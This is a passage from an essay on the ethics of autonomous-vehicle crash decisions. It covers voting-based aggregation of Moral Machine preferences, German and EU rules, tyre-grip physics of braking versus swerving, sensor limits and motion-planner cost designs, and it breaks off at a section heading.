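1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes from each voter.
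2. Learn a model of each voter. The model describes an outcome x by 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs are in it and whether they are crossing legally. The voter has a weight for each number, and the outcome's score is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights.
3. Average the weights of all voters into one list. This happens in advance, because a car could not consult a million models in a split second.
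4. In an emergency, score the outcomes that are still possible and choose the one with the highest score.

If voter i has the list of weights β_i and there are N voters, the car chooses the x that maximises

$$\bar{\beta}\cdot x, \qquad \bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

The method gives every outcome a single number, so the choices cannot form a cycle. It breaks cycles by counting how strongly people feel, which a simple vote ignores. Suppose the three voters above gave the options these scores out of ten.

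| | Wall | Crossing | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Voter 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

The car hits the wall, although two of the three voters would have preferred it to mount the pavement. Whether this is fair depends on whether a score of ten reflects the same strength of preference for each voter. Moral Machine players never rated how strongly they felt, so the model has to estimate strength from how consistently they chose.

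Noothigattu and colleagues intended the system as a last resort, for use only after every technical way of avoiding the crash and every legal rule had failed to settle the matter. They also proved that, in their averaged model, the top-scoring outcome would at least tie for first under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules qualify, so within this model there seems to be no need to argue about which one to use. But the model treats disagreement as random scatter around one shared set of scores, which does not describe a public divided into opposed camps.

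To test the averaging, the team compared the averaged model's choices with the results of an election among samples of the individual voter models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. This is good evidence that averaging the models loses little, but not that the models match the people. Each player had made only about 14 choices, and the software had to estimate 23 weights from them. In the team's own simulations, which had just ten weights per voter, models picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time when learned from 30 choices and 92.4 per cent when learned from 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that 14 choices may be too few, and cited later work that predicts better by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. Some players may also have been careless or poorly informed, but the team expected much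 of that noise to cancel out across voters. They also conceded that people may object to a car's using gender or profession at all, and that the data do not cover probabilities or degrees of injury.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) traces how an opinion survey turned into a proposed rule. Awad, Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan co-wrote the Moral Machine study and also worked on the voting system, although they had warned policymakers in the study not to treat its data as decisive.

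A more specific criticism concerns minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population with two camps, whose members all agree within each camp. If each camp's list of weights is an arrow, the angle θ between the arrows measures how much they disagree, from 0° for identical views to 180° for opposite ones. The averaged arrow lies between them, at an angle φ from the majority's. Where the minority makes up a share α of the population,

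$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\theta}$$

and the minority gets its way in a fraction φ/θ of the cases that the camps dispute. With a minority of 30 per cent and an angle of 90°, that comes to about 26 per cent of disputes. At 150° it is only about 13 per cent. A minority therefore gets less than its share even when everybody answers honestly, and it does worst when it disagrees most. Averaging players from all over the world would do the same to a small country with unusual views.

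Voters may also answer dishonestly once they know that their answers will affect how cars behave. Suppose that 70 per cent of people want a weight of 0.4 on youth and 30 per cent want 1.0. Honest answers average 0.58, but if the majority all say 0.14, the average falls to about 0.4, the weight they wanted. Feffer and colleagues proved that in their model the majority can do this whatever the minority reports. Whenever the two camps reach a stable position, in which neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority gets its way on every disputed point. Sometimes no stable position exists, because the camps are nearly equal in size and nearly opposite in view.

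Other procedures have drawbacks too. Taking the median of each weight leaves individuals no reason to lie, but with two camps the majority always wins. Drawing one citizen at random and using that person's weights for everybody rewards honesty and gives the minority a chance of winning equal to its share of the population, yet few people would want a lottery to settle whom cars kill. Feffer and colleagues concluded that better voting rules will not reconcile conflicting values without discussion between the people who hold them. Real populations are more varied than two unanimous camps, so their percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Their results still support the argument's third step, because every procedure they examined gives somebody reasonable grounds for complaint.

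### Approving of a car and buying it

Asking what the public prefers also assumes that each person has one preference. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people want different things as citizens and as customers. They ran six online studies with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each study described a car that could sacrifice its own passengers to save pedestrians.

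| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Median likelihood of buying: 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 4 | 267 | Median points out of 100 for a car that kills its passenger to save ten: 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for the participant's own purchase |
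| 5 | 376 | Average support for a law requiring the sacrifice stayed below 50 out of 100 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | Median likelihood of buying: 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths, 59 if it did not |

In the third study, participants imagined riding with another person, such as a family member. Those who pictured a relative in the car still rated the sacrifice as moral on average, but they did not want to buy a car that would make it.

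Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person gains by not cooperating. Governments often respond to such dilemmas by compelling cooperation, for example by requiring children to be vaccinated before starting school. Compulsion may backfire here, because a rule that minimises deaths could put people off buying self-driving cars. If those cars are much safer than human drivers, the delay in adopting them could kill more people than the rule saves.

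These are stated intentions from 2015, when hardly anybody could buy such a car, and Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample of Americans. The researchers warned that attitudes might change. The conflict also depends on private purchase, since a person who hails a driverless taxi doesn't choose its software. But all the participants lived in one country, and many apparently held both views at once, so the conflict would remain even if cultures didn't differ. Most participants agreed about what a car should do, but that agreement didn't extend to wanting a law that required it.

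### What German law settles

Germany made rules without waiting for the public to agree. In 2016, its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car company executives and a Catholic bishop. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules, three of which deal with dilemma crashes.

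Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, so a car must accept harm to either if that will prevent an injury to a person. The commission knew that damage to property can have wider effects. Hitting a road tanker may cause an oil spill, and a crash that cuts the power to a city may hurt many people. It still adopted the rule, reasoning that nobody could yet build a perfect one and that a workable rule would reduce harm in most cases.

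Under rule 8, a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the particular situation to be standardised, or to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. A court can excuse a driver's desperate decision afterwards, but that does not mean a programmer can write the same decision into a car's software beforehand. The commission thus partly agreed with critics of rankings, though because situations vary rather than because cultures do.

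Rule 9 bans any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. People who create a traffic risk may not sacrifice people who are not involved in it. But under the rule, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries look inconsistent. The Ethics Commission reconciled them partly by considering when the decision is made. Germany's constitutional court had ruled in 2006, in a case about the country's aviation security law, that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. But when engineers write software, nobody knows who the victims will be. A program that lowers everybody's risk equally is in the interest even of those it later harms, just as vaccination is in everybody's interest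 although a few people will react badly. The commission refused to conclude from this that a car may kill one person to save several. It thought the answer might be different if all the possible victims were already in danger and the car could only limit the number of deaths, but its members could not agree and recommended further study. A similar distinction troubled Thomson, between turning a threat onto somebody who was safe and reducing the number of people it hits.

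Germany's parliament passed an act on autonomous driving in 2021. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the act requires a car's accident-avoidance system to aim to avoid and reduce damage, to give human life the highest priority if an accident is unavoidable, and not to weigh people by characteristics such as age and sex. In the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government argued that a general rule is a better framework for programmers than a list of answers to particular dilemmas, which would always have gaps. It derived the limits on any such rule from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life, without using a survey of preferences.

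The bill adopted only part of what the commission had agreed. Its provisions on accident avoidance leave out the ban on setting victims off against one another and the protection for uninvolved people, and they contain nothing about how many people a car may hit to save how many others. German law therefore shows that a state can make a rule despite disagreement, but the rule is much shorter than a full ranking and omits the hardest comparisons.

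### European and international rules

In its 2020 report, the European Commission's expert group on the ethics of automated vehicles, which Bonnefon chaired, doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. It recommended judging the car by how it distributes risk whenever it drives, and accepting what it does in a crash if that follows from a way of driving that makes roads safer and treats different kinds of road user more equally.

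The European Union then adopted a ban much like Germany's in its 2022 technical regulation for approving fully automated vehicles. When a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics, and it may not put the safety of people inside the car ahead of the safety of people outside. The regulation applies in Germany and France, although the Moral Machine's clustering grouped France with Latin America rather than with its neighbours. Players in that group had unusually strong preferences for sparing the young, women and fit people, but the regulation does not allow a car to consider age, sex or fitness.

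A wider agreement followed on 24 June 2026, when the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted a regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their system does not pose an unreasonable risk. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method of validation meant to prevent "fragmented national approaches". The regulation is not yet final. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July as draft Regulation No. 185, and it counts as adopted only after a further six months in which countries can object.

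Countries can share a requirement of this kind without agreeing on whom to spare, because a manufacturer can argue that a car's overall risk is acceptable without saying how the car would choose between a child and a pensioner. This is some evidence that a worldwide rule does not need worldwide moral agreement. A critic of ranking potential victims could also fairly take it as a sign that governments can do without such a ranking.

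### What a ban on personal characteristics removes

The nine factors in the Moral Machine show how much of the disagreement the German rules settle.

| Factor | Position under the German rules |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Humans come first |
| Age, gender, fitness | The car must ignore them |
| Social status | The lists of examples omit it, but it is hard to see what else it is if not a personal characteristic |
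| More or fewer people | The commission allows general programming to reduce injuries; the bill has no rule |
| Pedestrians or passengers | The commission protects people who are not involved; the bill has no rule |
| Legal or illegal crossing | No explicit rule |
| Staying in lane or swerving | No explicit rule |

The ban covers the traits on which groups of countries differ most. If a car may not use any of these traits, nobody has to decide how much they should count.

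It also removes one source of reversals, the conflict between youth and numbers when a car must hit either one child or three pensioners. If age is ignored, the choice is between one person and three, and players in every country preferred to save the larger group. A country's weights can still conflict in other cases, such as a choice between three people crossing against the signal and one crossing legally. But in most countries the preference for saving more people was stronger than the preference for saving those crossing legally, so such reversals should be rarer, as far as anyone can compare the two effects.

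The ban is itself a moral position, and it overrides the preference for the young that Moral Machine players expressed. A government can defend the ban by pointing out that most of Bigman and Gray's British and American participants chose equal treatment when given the option. People in the Southern countries, where the preference for the young is strongest, might accept the ban as fair or see it as one more foreign standard.

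Disagreement about the remaining factors can be just as serious. The ban does not settle whether a car should kill its passenger to save two pedestrians, a question on which Bonnefon and colleagues found that people's own views conflicted. It also does not settle whether a car may swerve into one bystander to save five people in the road. The German commission took a firm position on that question, but many people who accept Thomson's switch case might disagree with it.

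A ban on weighing people by age may also fail to stop age from affecting the outcome. An older pedestrian is more likely to die from the same impact than a young adult. A car programmed only to minimise expected deaths would therefore tend to steer towards the young adult if it could tell the two apart. Its makers could say they had valued both lives equally and merely predicted the injuries accurately. The young adult could answer that the car had chosen a victim by physical constitution, which rule 9 prohibits. Neither the commission's rules nor the text of the German bill settles who is right.

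## What a car can know and do in the last seconds before a crash

To hit a young adult instead of a pensioner, a car would need software that could tell them apart and enough tyre grip to steer towards either one. According to the argument from encoding, sensors and predictions are too unreliable for that in the last moments before a crash. The car would also have little time or grip left to change course.

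### States with no way out

The exact definition of an unavoidable collision comes from robotics. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines such a state as one from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle, whatever path it follows. The state includes speed as well as position, since a robot one metre from a wall can stop in time if it is crawling but not if it is moving at full speed.

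For a car, let s be the state of the car and everything around it, and let U(s) be the set of manoeuvres that its brakes, steering and tyres allow. C(u) is the set of people and things that the car hits if it performs manoeuvre u. The collision is unavoidable if

$$C(u) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } u \in U(s)$$

A dilemma crash has to meet a further condition. If H(u) is the set of people whom u harms, there must be two manoeuvres, u₁ and u₂, each of which harms somebody whom the other would spare:

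$$H(u_1)\setminus H(u_2) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad H(u_2)\setminus H(u_1) \neq \varnothing$$

A car sliding on ice towards a bus queue cannot avoid a collision, but there is no dilemma if every remaining manoeuvre would hit the same people. There is also no dilemma if a car must hit either a cyclist or a fence, and hitting the fence would hurt nobody.

Applying the definition requires a correct prediction of what everyone else will do. In an ERCIM News article, Fraichard explained that engineers who had such a prediction could design a vehicle that provably never collides. Real cars don't have one, and if the software allows for every position that each pedestrian and vehicle could reach, those positions soon cover the whole road and leave no safe path. Most self-driving vehicles therefore work with probabilities, which can reduce the risk of a collision but cannot rule one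 out. Fraichard suggested settling for weaker guarantees that engineers can prove, such as the vehicle being at rest if a collision happens.

Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, accepted that cars on real roads can make inevitable collision states less likely but can't eliminate them. In one of his examples, a driver approaches a stationary queue at speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the movement looks identical to the start of a rear-end crash. A car that took evasive action every time would itself be dangerous.

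A collision may therefore become unavoidable before the car's data show any sign of it. If a child is about to step out from behind a parked van, the car may already be too close to stop while its sensors still show an empty road. Software can also mistake a harmless scene for a dilemma. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, point out that a car would first have to work out from probabilities whether it faces a choice between victims at all. A car should not drive into other cars just because a child alone on the pavement might run into the road.

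### Braking and steering share the same grip

A car can change its speed or direction only through the small patches of rubber that touch the road. The force they can provide is limited, and the limit applies to braking and steering together:

$$a_x^2 + a_y^2 \le (\mu g)^2$$

Here a_x is the deceleration from braking, a_y is the sideways acceleration from steering, g is 9.81 m/s², and μ measures the grip between tyre and road. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) uses μ values of about 1.0 for a dry road, 0.65 for a wet one, 0.35 for snow and 0.15 for ice.

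Take a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a road with a grip of 0.8, which allows an acceleration of 7.85 m/s² in any direction. A pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead, and 0.3 seconds pass before the brakes or steering take effect. The car covers 4.2 metres in that time, which leaves 7.8. If it then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the pedestrian at

$$\sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 7.85 \times 7.83} \approx 8.4 \text{ m/s}$$

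or about 30 km/h. If it steers as hard as it can and does not brake, it reaches the pedestrian 0.564 seconds after it starts to turn, and by then it has moved sideways by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 7.85 \times 0.564^2 \approx 1.25 \text{ m}$$

This is only just enough to miss a pedestrian in the middle of the car's path, because a car 1.8 metres wide has to move about 1.2 metres, half its own width plus half the pedestrian's. The car is also moving sideways at 4.4 m/s by then. Stopping that sideways movement with the same grip takes another 1.25 metres, by which time the car has left its lane and is on the pavement or facing oncoming traffic.

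The car can also do some of each. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so it can use 71 per cent of its grip for braking and 71 per cent for steering at the same time. The table compares the three manoeuvres. Its last column uses a formula for a pedestrian's risk of death at an impact speed of v km/h, which Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, took from a study of German crashes:

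$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,6.9 - 0.09v}}$$

| Manoeuvre | Forward speed at the pedestrian | Sideways movement | Risk of death for anyone hit at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 30 km/h | None | 1.5% |
| Equal braking and steering | 37 km/h | 1.16 m | 2.8% |
| Full steering | 50 km/h | 1.25 m | 8.3% |

With the mixed manoeuvre, the car moves only about eight centimetres less to the side than with full steering, and it reaches the pedestrian 13 km/h slower. All the steering figures overstate what a real car could do, because they are calculated for a single point whose tyres produce their full sideways force instantly.

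The distance a car needs to stop grows roughly with the square of its speed. *The region of inevitable collision*, part of a robotics textbook, shows the region from which a vehicle cannot avoid an obstacle growing in the same way. The distance a car needs to move 1.2 metres aside grows only in proportion to its speed. With the same grip and delay as before, the distances are:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer clear | Gap between them |
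|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.9 m | 7.1 m | None |
| 50 km/h | 16.5 m | 11.8 m | 4.6 m (0.33 seconds) |
| 100 km/h | 57.5 m | 23.7 m | 33.8 m (1.2 seconds) |

At 30 km/h, swerving cannot save a pedestrian whom the car would hit if it braked. At 50 km/h it can, but only if the pedestrian first appears between about 12 and 16.5 metres ahead. Beyond about 16.5 metres the car can stop in time, and closer than about 12 metres it hits the pedestrian even if it steers. Swerving would replace one victim with another only if someone else were standing in the car's new path. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) describes a similar coincidence for human drivers. To face such a choice, they must notice the danger early enough to consider an alternative, have only one other path, which also ends in a fatal collision, and still have time to steer into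 it.

### The case for braking in a straight line

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) describes a general version of the dilemma in which a well-maintained car is about to crash. It will hit one thing if it brakes in a straight line and another if it swerves while braking, and neither is a vehicle on the road. Davnall uses the physics of tyres to argue that the car should not choose between victims. The argument has four steps.

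1. Most of the danger comes from the car's speed, so the car should lose as much speed as it can before impact.
2. Steering uses grip that the car could have used for braking, so a swerving car hits harder.
3. A swerving car is more likely to skid, and a skidding car is harder to control and harder for other people to avoid.
4. A swerve could make up for these risks only if the software knew that hitting whatever is straight ahead would be far worse, and it cannot reliably know that.

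A sliding tyre grips less than a rolling one, and a car that skids may also spin and hit something side-on, which is much more dangerous for the people inside than hitting it head-on. Davnall cites British research which found that drivers in collisions at 30 mph (48 km/h) had a 3 per cent risk of death in a frontal impact and a 25 per cent risk in an impact on the driver's side. At 40 mph (64 km/h), the risks were 17 and 85 per cent.

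People's reactions are another reason to go straight. Children who have run into the road may jump back towards the pavement, into the path of a swerving car. An emergency stop is easier for them to predict, and it is what other drivers expect and traffic law calls for. Davnall quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, who said in 2016 that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

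If Davnall is right, a car doesn't need a ranking of whom or what to hit in these cases. It only has to detect that something is in the way, and the same rule will work in Japan and Mexico even if their citizens disagree about whom to save.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

Wet and icy roads strengthen Davnall's argument. In the worked example, on snow with a grip of 0.35, full braking reduces the impact speed only to 42 km/h, but full steering moves the car just 55 centimetres sideways, so the car still hits the pedestrian. In simulations by Arab and colleagues with one second left before impact, no manoeuvre avoided the crash at any speed once grip fell below 0.3.

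The software may also misjudge the grip. If it assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8 when the true value is 0.5, a braking car hits the pedestrian at 39 km/h instead of the expected 30. A car that relied on steering moves only 78 centimetres sideways and hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h.

High speed and an empty lane weaken the argument. Arab and colleagues simulated a car approaching a T-junction where a slow truck blocks the road. In 1,165 runs on a dry road, they varied the car's speed from 30 to 72 km/h and the time to collision from 0.25 to 2.95 seconds. Braking alone avoided the crash in 45 per cent of runs, while manoeuvres that included steering avoided it in 81 per cent and cut the average impact speed from 18.9 to about 9 km/h. Between 57 and 72 km/h, steering round the truck succeeded in 46 per cent of runs and braking in 18 per cent. (Arab and colleagues write that braking alone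 avoided no crashes above about 56 km/h, which seems to conflict with their own table.) In eight further runs, steering past the truck always worked when the gap was wide and never when it was narrow.

In these simulations, a successful swerve led to open road, whereas in Davnall's dilemma both paths end in a collision. The results therefore don't apply to the dilemma, but they count against Davnall's broader claim that a self-driving car never has a good reason to prefer swerving when its own motion is the main danger. When the next lane is empty, the collision is avoidable, and a rule that forbids swerving will cause some crashes. Davnall would reply that the car has to be sure the lane is empty and the road surface is sound, which the simulations assumed it could be.

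Porav and Newman tested steering in more crowded scenes. They used trial and error in a driving simulator to train a network to brake and steer when a collision was at most 1.5 seconds away, with up to ten other cars and ten other pedestrians nearby. They penalised one version for the estimated injuries to everyone involved. With half a second left at 72 km/h, this version reduced pedestrians' risk of severe injury to 1.1 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent for straight-line braking. It also reduced the risk to people in cars. Davnall's rule is therefore probably not the best response in every single-car emergency, even with other people around. But unlike a real car, the network was told exactly which parts of the image were people and cars, and it didn't have to deal with anyone trying to get out of the way.

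Davnall sets failed brakes aside, arguing that brakes rarely fail without warning and that a self-driving car should require a service long before they do. That is reasonable for designing cars, but the argument then does not apply to the Moral Machine, where the brakes have always failed. A car without brakes cannot brake in a straight line, but it can use all its grip for steering.

Davnall also admits that the argument is incomplete when other vehicles are involved. Even a stationary car will suffer a severe crash if a truck hits it head-on, and sharp braking can cause a rear-end collision. In one of Davnall's examples, a tarpaulin blows into the road while a large truck is following too closely, and it would be safer to brake gently and run over the tarpaulin than to stop. But the software would have to recognise the tarpaulin to make that choice, and a mistake could kill somebody.

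*How to Brake?* (2025) examines a similar problem with three cars in a line. The front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car does the same after a delay. The middle car has to choose how hard to brake, and the harm in each collision depends on the difference in speed between the cars. If the middle car brakes harder, it hits the front car less hard, but the rear car hits it harder. The car's software therefore has to distribute harm between different people even when the car doesn't swerve.

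### What sensors can tell

Sensors usually give good estimates of an object's position, speed and general type. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted realistic images of pedestrians and stationary cars into recordings of real drives. An ordinary object detector found the added object in 99.3 per cent of the front-camera images. The objects were close and clearly visible, so this result does not cover pedestrians who are hard to see on a wet night or hidden behind a van.

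A car may detect a person and still not react. Theodoridis and colleagues gave the edited recordings to six recent neural networks that plan a car's path from camera images, and compared the plans with those for the original recordings. The objects were in the car's path, 0.5 to 2 seconds ahead, and the car was travelling at no more than 40 km/h. With a second or more to go, prompt braking at 8 m/s² would have prevented the collision. Yet four of the networks barely changed their plans, and when they did collide, they had reduced the impact speed by less than 2 km/h on average. In the best result, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62 per cent of one network's plans were still unsafe.

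Two of the networks also generated written reasoning, and they often failed to respond to a pedestrian that the reasoning mentioned. Another network braked much harder after a short period of extra training on edited scenes, so the weakness seems fixable. But a ranking of pedestrians would be useless in a network that hardly brakes for any of them.

Many of the features in proposed rankings are much harder to detect than a pedestrian's position.

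- Age: height is a clue, but an adult may be short, crouching or in a wheelchair. Davnall notes that clothing hides people's build and that people of the same age can look very different.
- Numbers: a car's sensors see a crowd from the side, so people at the front hide those behind. Counting the passengers in another car is harder still, because its roof, pillars and seats block the view.
- Status and conduct: executives do not always wear suits, and a person who staggers may be ill, not drunk. To find out, a car would need personal data about everybody nearby before any emergency began.
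- Who would die: small changes in the angle or speed of impact can make a large difference to a pedestrian's injuries, and some people are much frailer than others.

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of surveys about automated vehicles, warns that dilemmas full of such personal details give the public unrealistic expectations of what cars can do. Sensors also sometimes detect objects that do not exist, and Robohub's *slow down that runaway ethical trolley* notes that emergency braking and steering systems in ordinary cars occasionally react to them. If a car brakes for one of these objects, it may cause a rear-end collision, but if it swerves, it could hit someone on the pavement.

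### How uncertainty can outweigh a preference

Suppose a rule counts a child's death as 1.5 times as bad as an adult's. The expected harm of a manoeuvre is then

$$\text{chance of a hit} \times \text{chance of death at that speed} \times \text{average weight}$$

In the earlier example, a car cannot stop for a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. If that pedestrian is a child and an adult stands the same distance ahead but to one side, the car will certainly hit one of them. Braking in a straight line hits the child, with an expected harm of 0.015 × 1.5, or about 0.022. Equal braking and steering hits the adult at a higher speed, with an expected harm of 0.028 × 1, or 0.028. The car therefore hits the child, even though the rule favours children and the software has identified both people correctly.

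The rule would change what the car did only if it gave the child a weight above about 1.9. If the software were only 60 per cent sure that the pedestrian was a child, the threshold would rise to about 2.4.

A preference has more influence when the impact speed is the same for both manoeuvres. In an example by Patrick Lin, a car can swerve left into an eight-year-old girl or right into an eighty-year-old woman, and will hit both if it goes straight. Here are some invented estimates for that case.

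| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person is a child | 60% | 40% |
| Average weight | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Chance that the swerve hits the person | 85% | 95% |
| Weight × chance of a hit | 1.11 | 1.14 |

The car swerves left, towards the person more likely to be a child. Uncertainty about age has reduced the 50 per cent extra weight given to a child to a difference of about 8 per cent between the two people, and a small difference in the estimated chance of a hit outweighs that. Errors in predicting injuries matter just as much. At around 30 km/h, an error of 5 km/h in the predicted impact speed changes the estimated risk of death by a factor of nearly 1.6, which is more than the full 50 per cent preference for children.

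Swerving is more likely to reduce expected deaths when there are many more people ahead than to the side. If five adults are straight ahead and one is to the side, braking into the five gives 5 × 0.015, or about 0.075 expected deaths, while swerving gives 0.028. Anyone who wants to minimise deaths then has a reason to reject Davnall's rule. But if two more people are hidden behind the one at the side, swerving gives 0.083 and is the worse choice, even without counting the risk of a skid. Lawlor's principle that pavements should stay protected might rule out swerving in either case.

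Uncertainty matters least when a car must choose between hitting a person and hitting an animal or a fence, because the difference in value is large and detectors are good at telling people from animals and objects. The difficulty of encoding preferences is therefore a strong argument against ranking people by age or status, a weaker one against counting people, and weakest against a simple rule that puts people before animals and property.

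### The time available

Roff points out in *The folly of trolleys* (2018) that the scene changes while a self-driving car's software is processing a set of sensor readings.

The camera images for two of the networks that Theodoridis and colleagues tested normally arrive every 0.1 seconds, and the six networks plan between 4 and 6.4 seconds ahead. One image can show where a pedestrian is, but measuring movement from images takes at least two. Porav and Newman's much smaller network needed 0.03 seconds per image on a graphics processor and 0.1 on an ordinary one, and larger networks generally take longer. These figures come from research systems, but they suggest that the 0.3-second delay in the worked example is plausible once the brakes have had time to respond. Changing only that delay gives these results:

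| Delay before full braking | Impact speed | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 18 km/h | 0.5% |
| 0.2 seconds | 25 km/h | 0.9% |
| 0.3 seconds | 30 km/h | 1.5% |
| 0.4 seconds | 34 km/h | 2.2% |
| 0.5 seconds | 38 km/h | 3.1% |

The car can brake at once, keep analysing new images while it slows, and steer if a clear path appears. If it instead waits for one more image to estimate a pedestrian's age with more certainty, the delay before braking grows from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds and the pedestrian's risk of death rises by about half. Even when the car brakes at once, the new images may come too late to help. In the worked example, a car braking fully from 50 km/h reaches the pedestrian about 0.7 seconds after the brakes take effect, and every metre it travels leaves less room to steer.

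## Writing preferences into a motion planner as costs and ranked rules

A car braking from 50 km/h in front of a pedestrian may have only 0.7 seconds left to change its path. A planner that runs every tenth of a second can still produce about seven new plans in that time, and it needs a rule for choosing the best one. Engineers can write a moral preference into that rule as a cost, a limit or a ranking. Researchers have built working planners with each of these, so software can apply a ranking of road users. But every way of writing down such a preference leads to some choices that its designers probably would not want.

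### How a planner chooses a path

The car follows the planner's lowest-cost candidate path for only a fraction of a second before the planner replans with new sensor data. Engineers call this cycle model predictive control.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that looks three seconds ahead. It starts from a rough plan, tries 1,000 random variations on the steering and acceleration, and shifts the plan towards the variations that score best. It does this 20 times, with smaller and fewer variations as it goes, so it scores about 11,000 paths to produce one plan.

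### One emergency under three rules

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Three candidate paths remain, with these invented estimates of the chance of serious injury.

| Path | Cyclist | People in the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Brake and edge over the centre line | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Brake and cross into the opposite lane | 0.9% | 6.0% |

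Let c₁(u) be the cyclist's risk on path u, in percentage points, and c₂(u) the risk to the people in the oncoming car. A weighted cost multiplies each risk by a weight and adds the results:

$$\min_u \; w_1 c_1(u) + w_2 c_2(u)$$

With both weights set to 1, the totals are 3.5, 3.0 and 6.9, and the car edges over the centre line.

A hard constraint excludes every path that breaks a limit, however good the path is otherwise. If the designer wants to protect the cyclist but will not expose people in another lane to a risk above 1 per cent, the planner solves

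$$\min_u \; c_1(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_2(u) \le 1$$

Only braking in lane respects the limit, so the car stays where it is.

A lexicographic ordering ranks the aims, and a lower-ranked aim counts only among paths that tie on every higher one. With the cyclist ranked first, path u beats path v if

$$c_1(u) < c_1(v), \quad \text{or} \quad c_1(u) = c_1(v) \text{ and } c_2(u) < c_2(v)$$

The car now crosses into the opposite lane, because 0.9 is less than 1.0.

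The car does three different things with the same estimates. A designer who knows only that cyclists deserve special protection cannot yet choose between them. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* favours something like the constraint. It argues that a car owes a duty of care even to someone who has just run a red light, and should do everything it physically can to avoid that person "without dragging anybody else into it". The German ethics commission's protection for uninvolved people also supports this approach.

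### Weights as exchange rates

A weight sets how much of one harm is worth accepting to avoid another. In the example, if the weight on the oncoming car stays at 1, the self-driving car brakes in lane when the weight on the cyclist is below 0.75, edges over when it is between 0.75 and 40, and crosses into the opposite lane when it is above 40. A weighted cost can therefore produce any of the three choices, but few people could say in advance whether a cyclist's injury should count 30 or 50 times as much as a motorist's.

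The problem is worse when the harms are of different kinds. Suppose a designer treats one percentage point of injury risk as equal to €10,000 of damage. The planner would then accept three extra points of risk to a cyclist to save a parked car worth €40,000, which German rule 7 forbids. Raising the weight on injury makes such trades rarer, but a large enough repair bill will still outweigh a small enough difference in risk. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) make the general point that a finite weighted sum usually permits trade-offs between ranks that the designer meant to keep separate. Halder and colleagues add that good weights vary a lot from one traffic scene to the next, and that engineers easily misread what a given weight will do.

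### When no path is within the limits

Constraints avoid these trades but can exclude every path. If the designer in the example also forbids any path that exposes the cyclist to a risk above 2 per cent, no path is left, because braking in lane violates the new limit and the other two paths violate the old one. The car must still take some path, so the designer needs a second rule for choosing one when none meets the constraints.

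Franziska Poszler, a business ethics researcher at the Technical University of Munich, told European Scientist that an earlier approach had reached a dead end because every option in many traffic situations violated some ethical principle. Her team instead worked with degrees of risk.

### A planner that shares out risk

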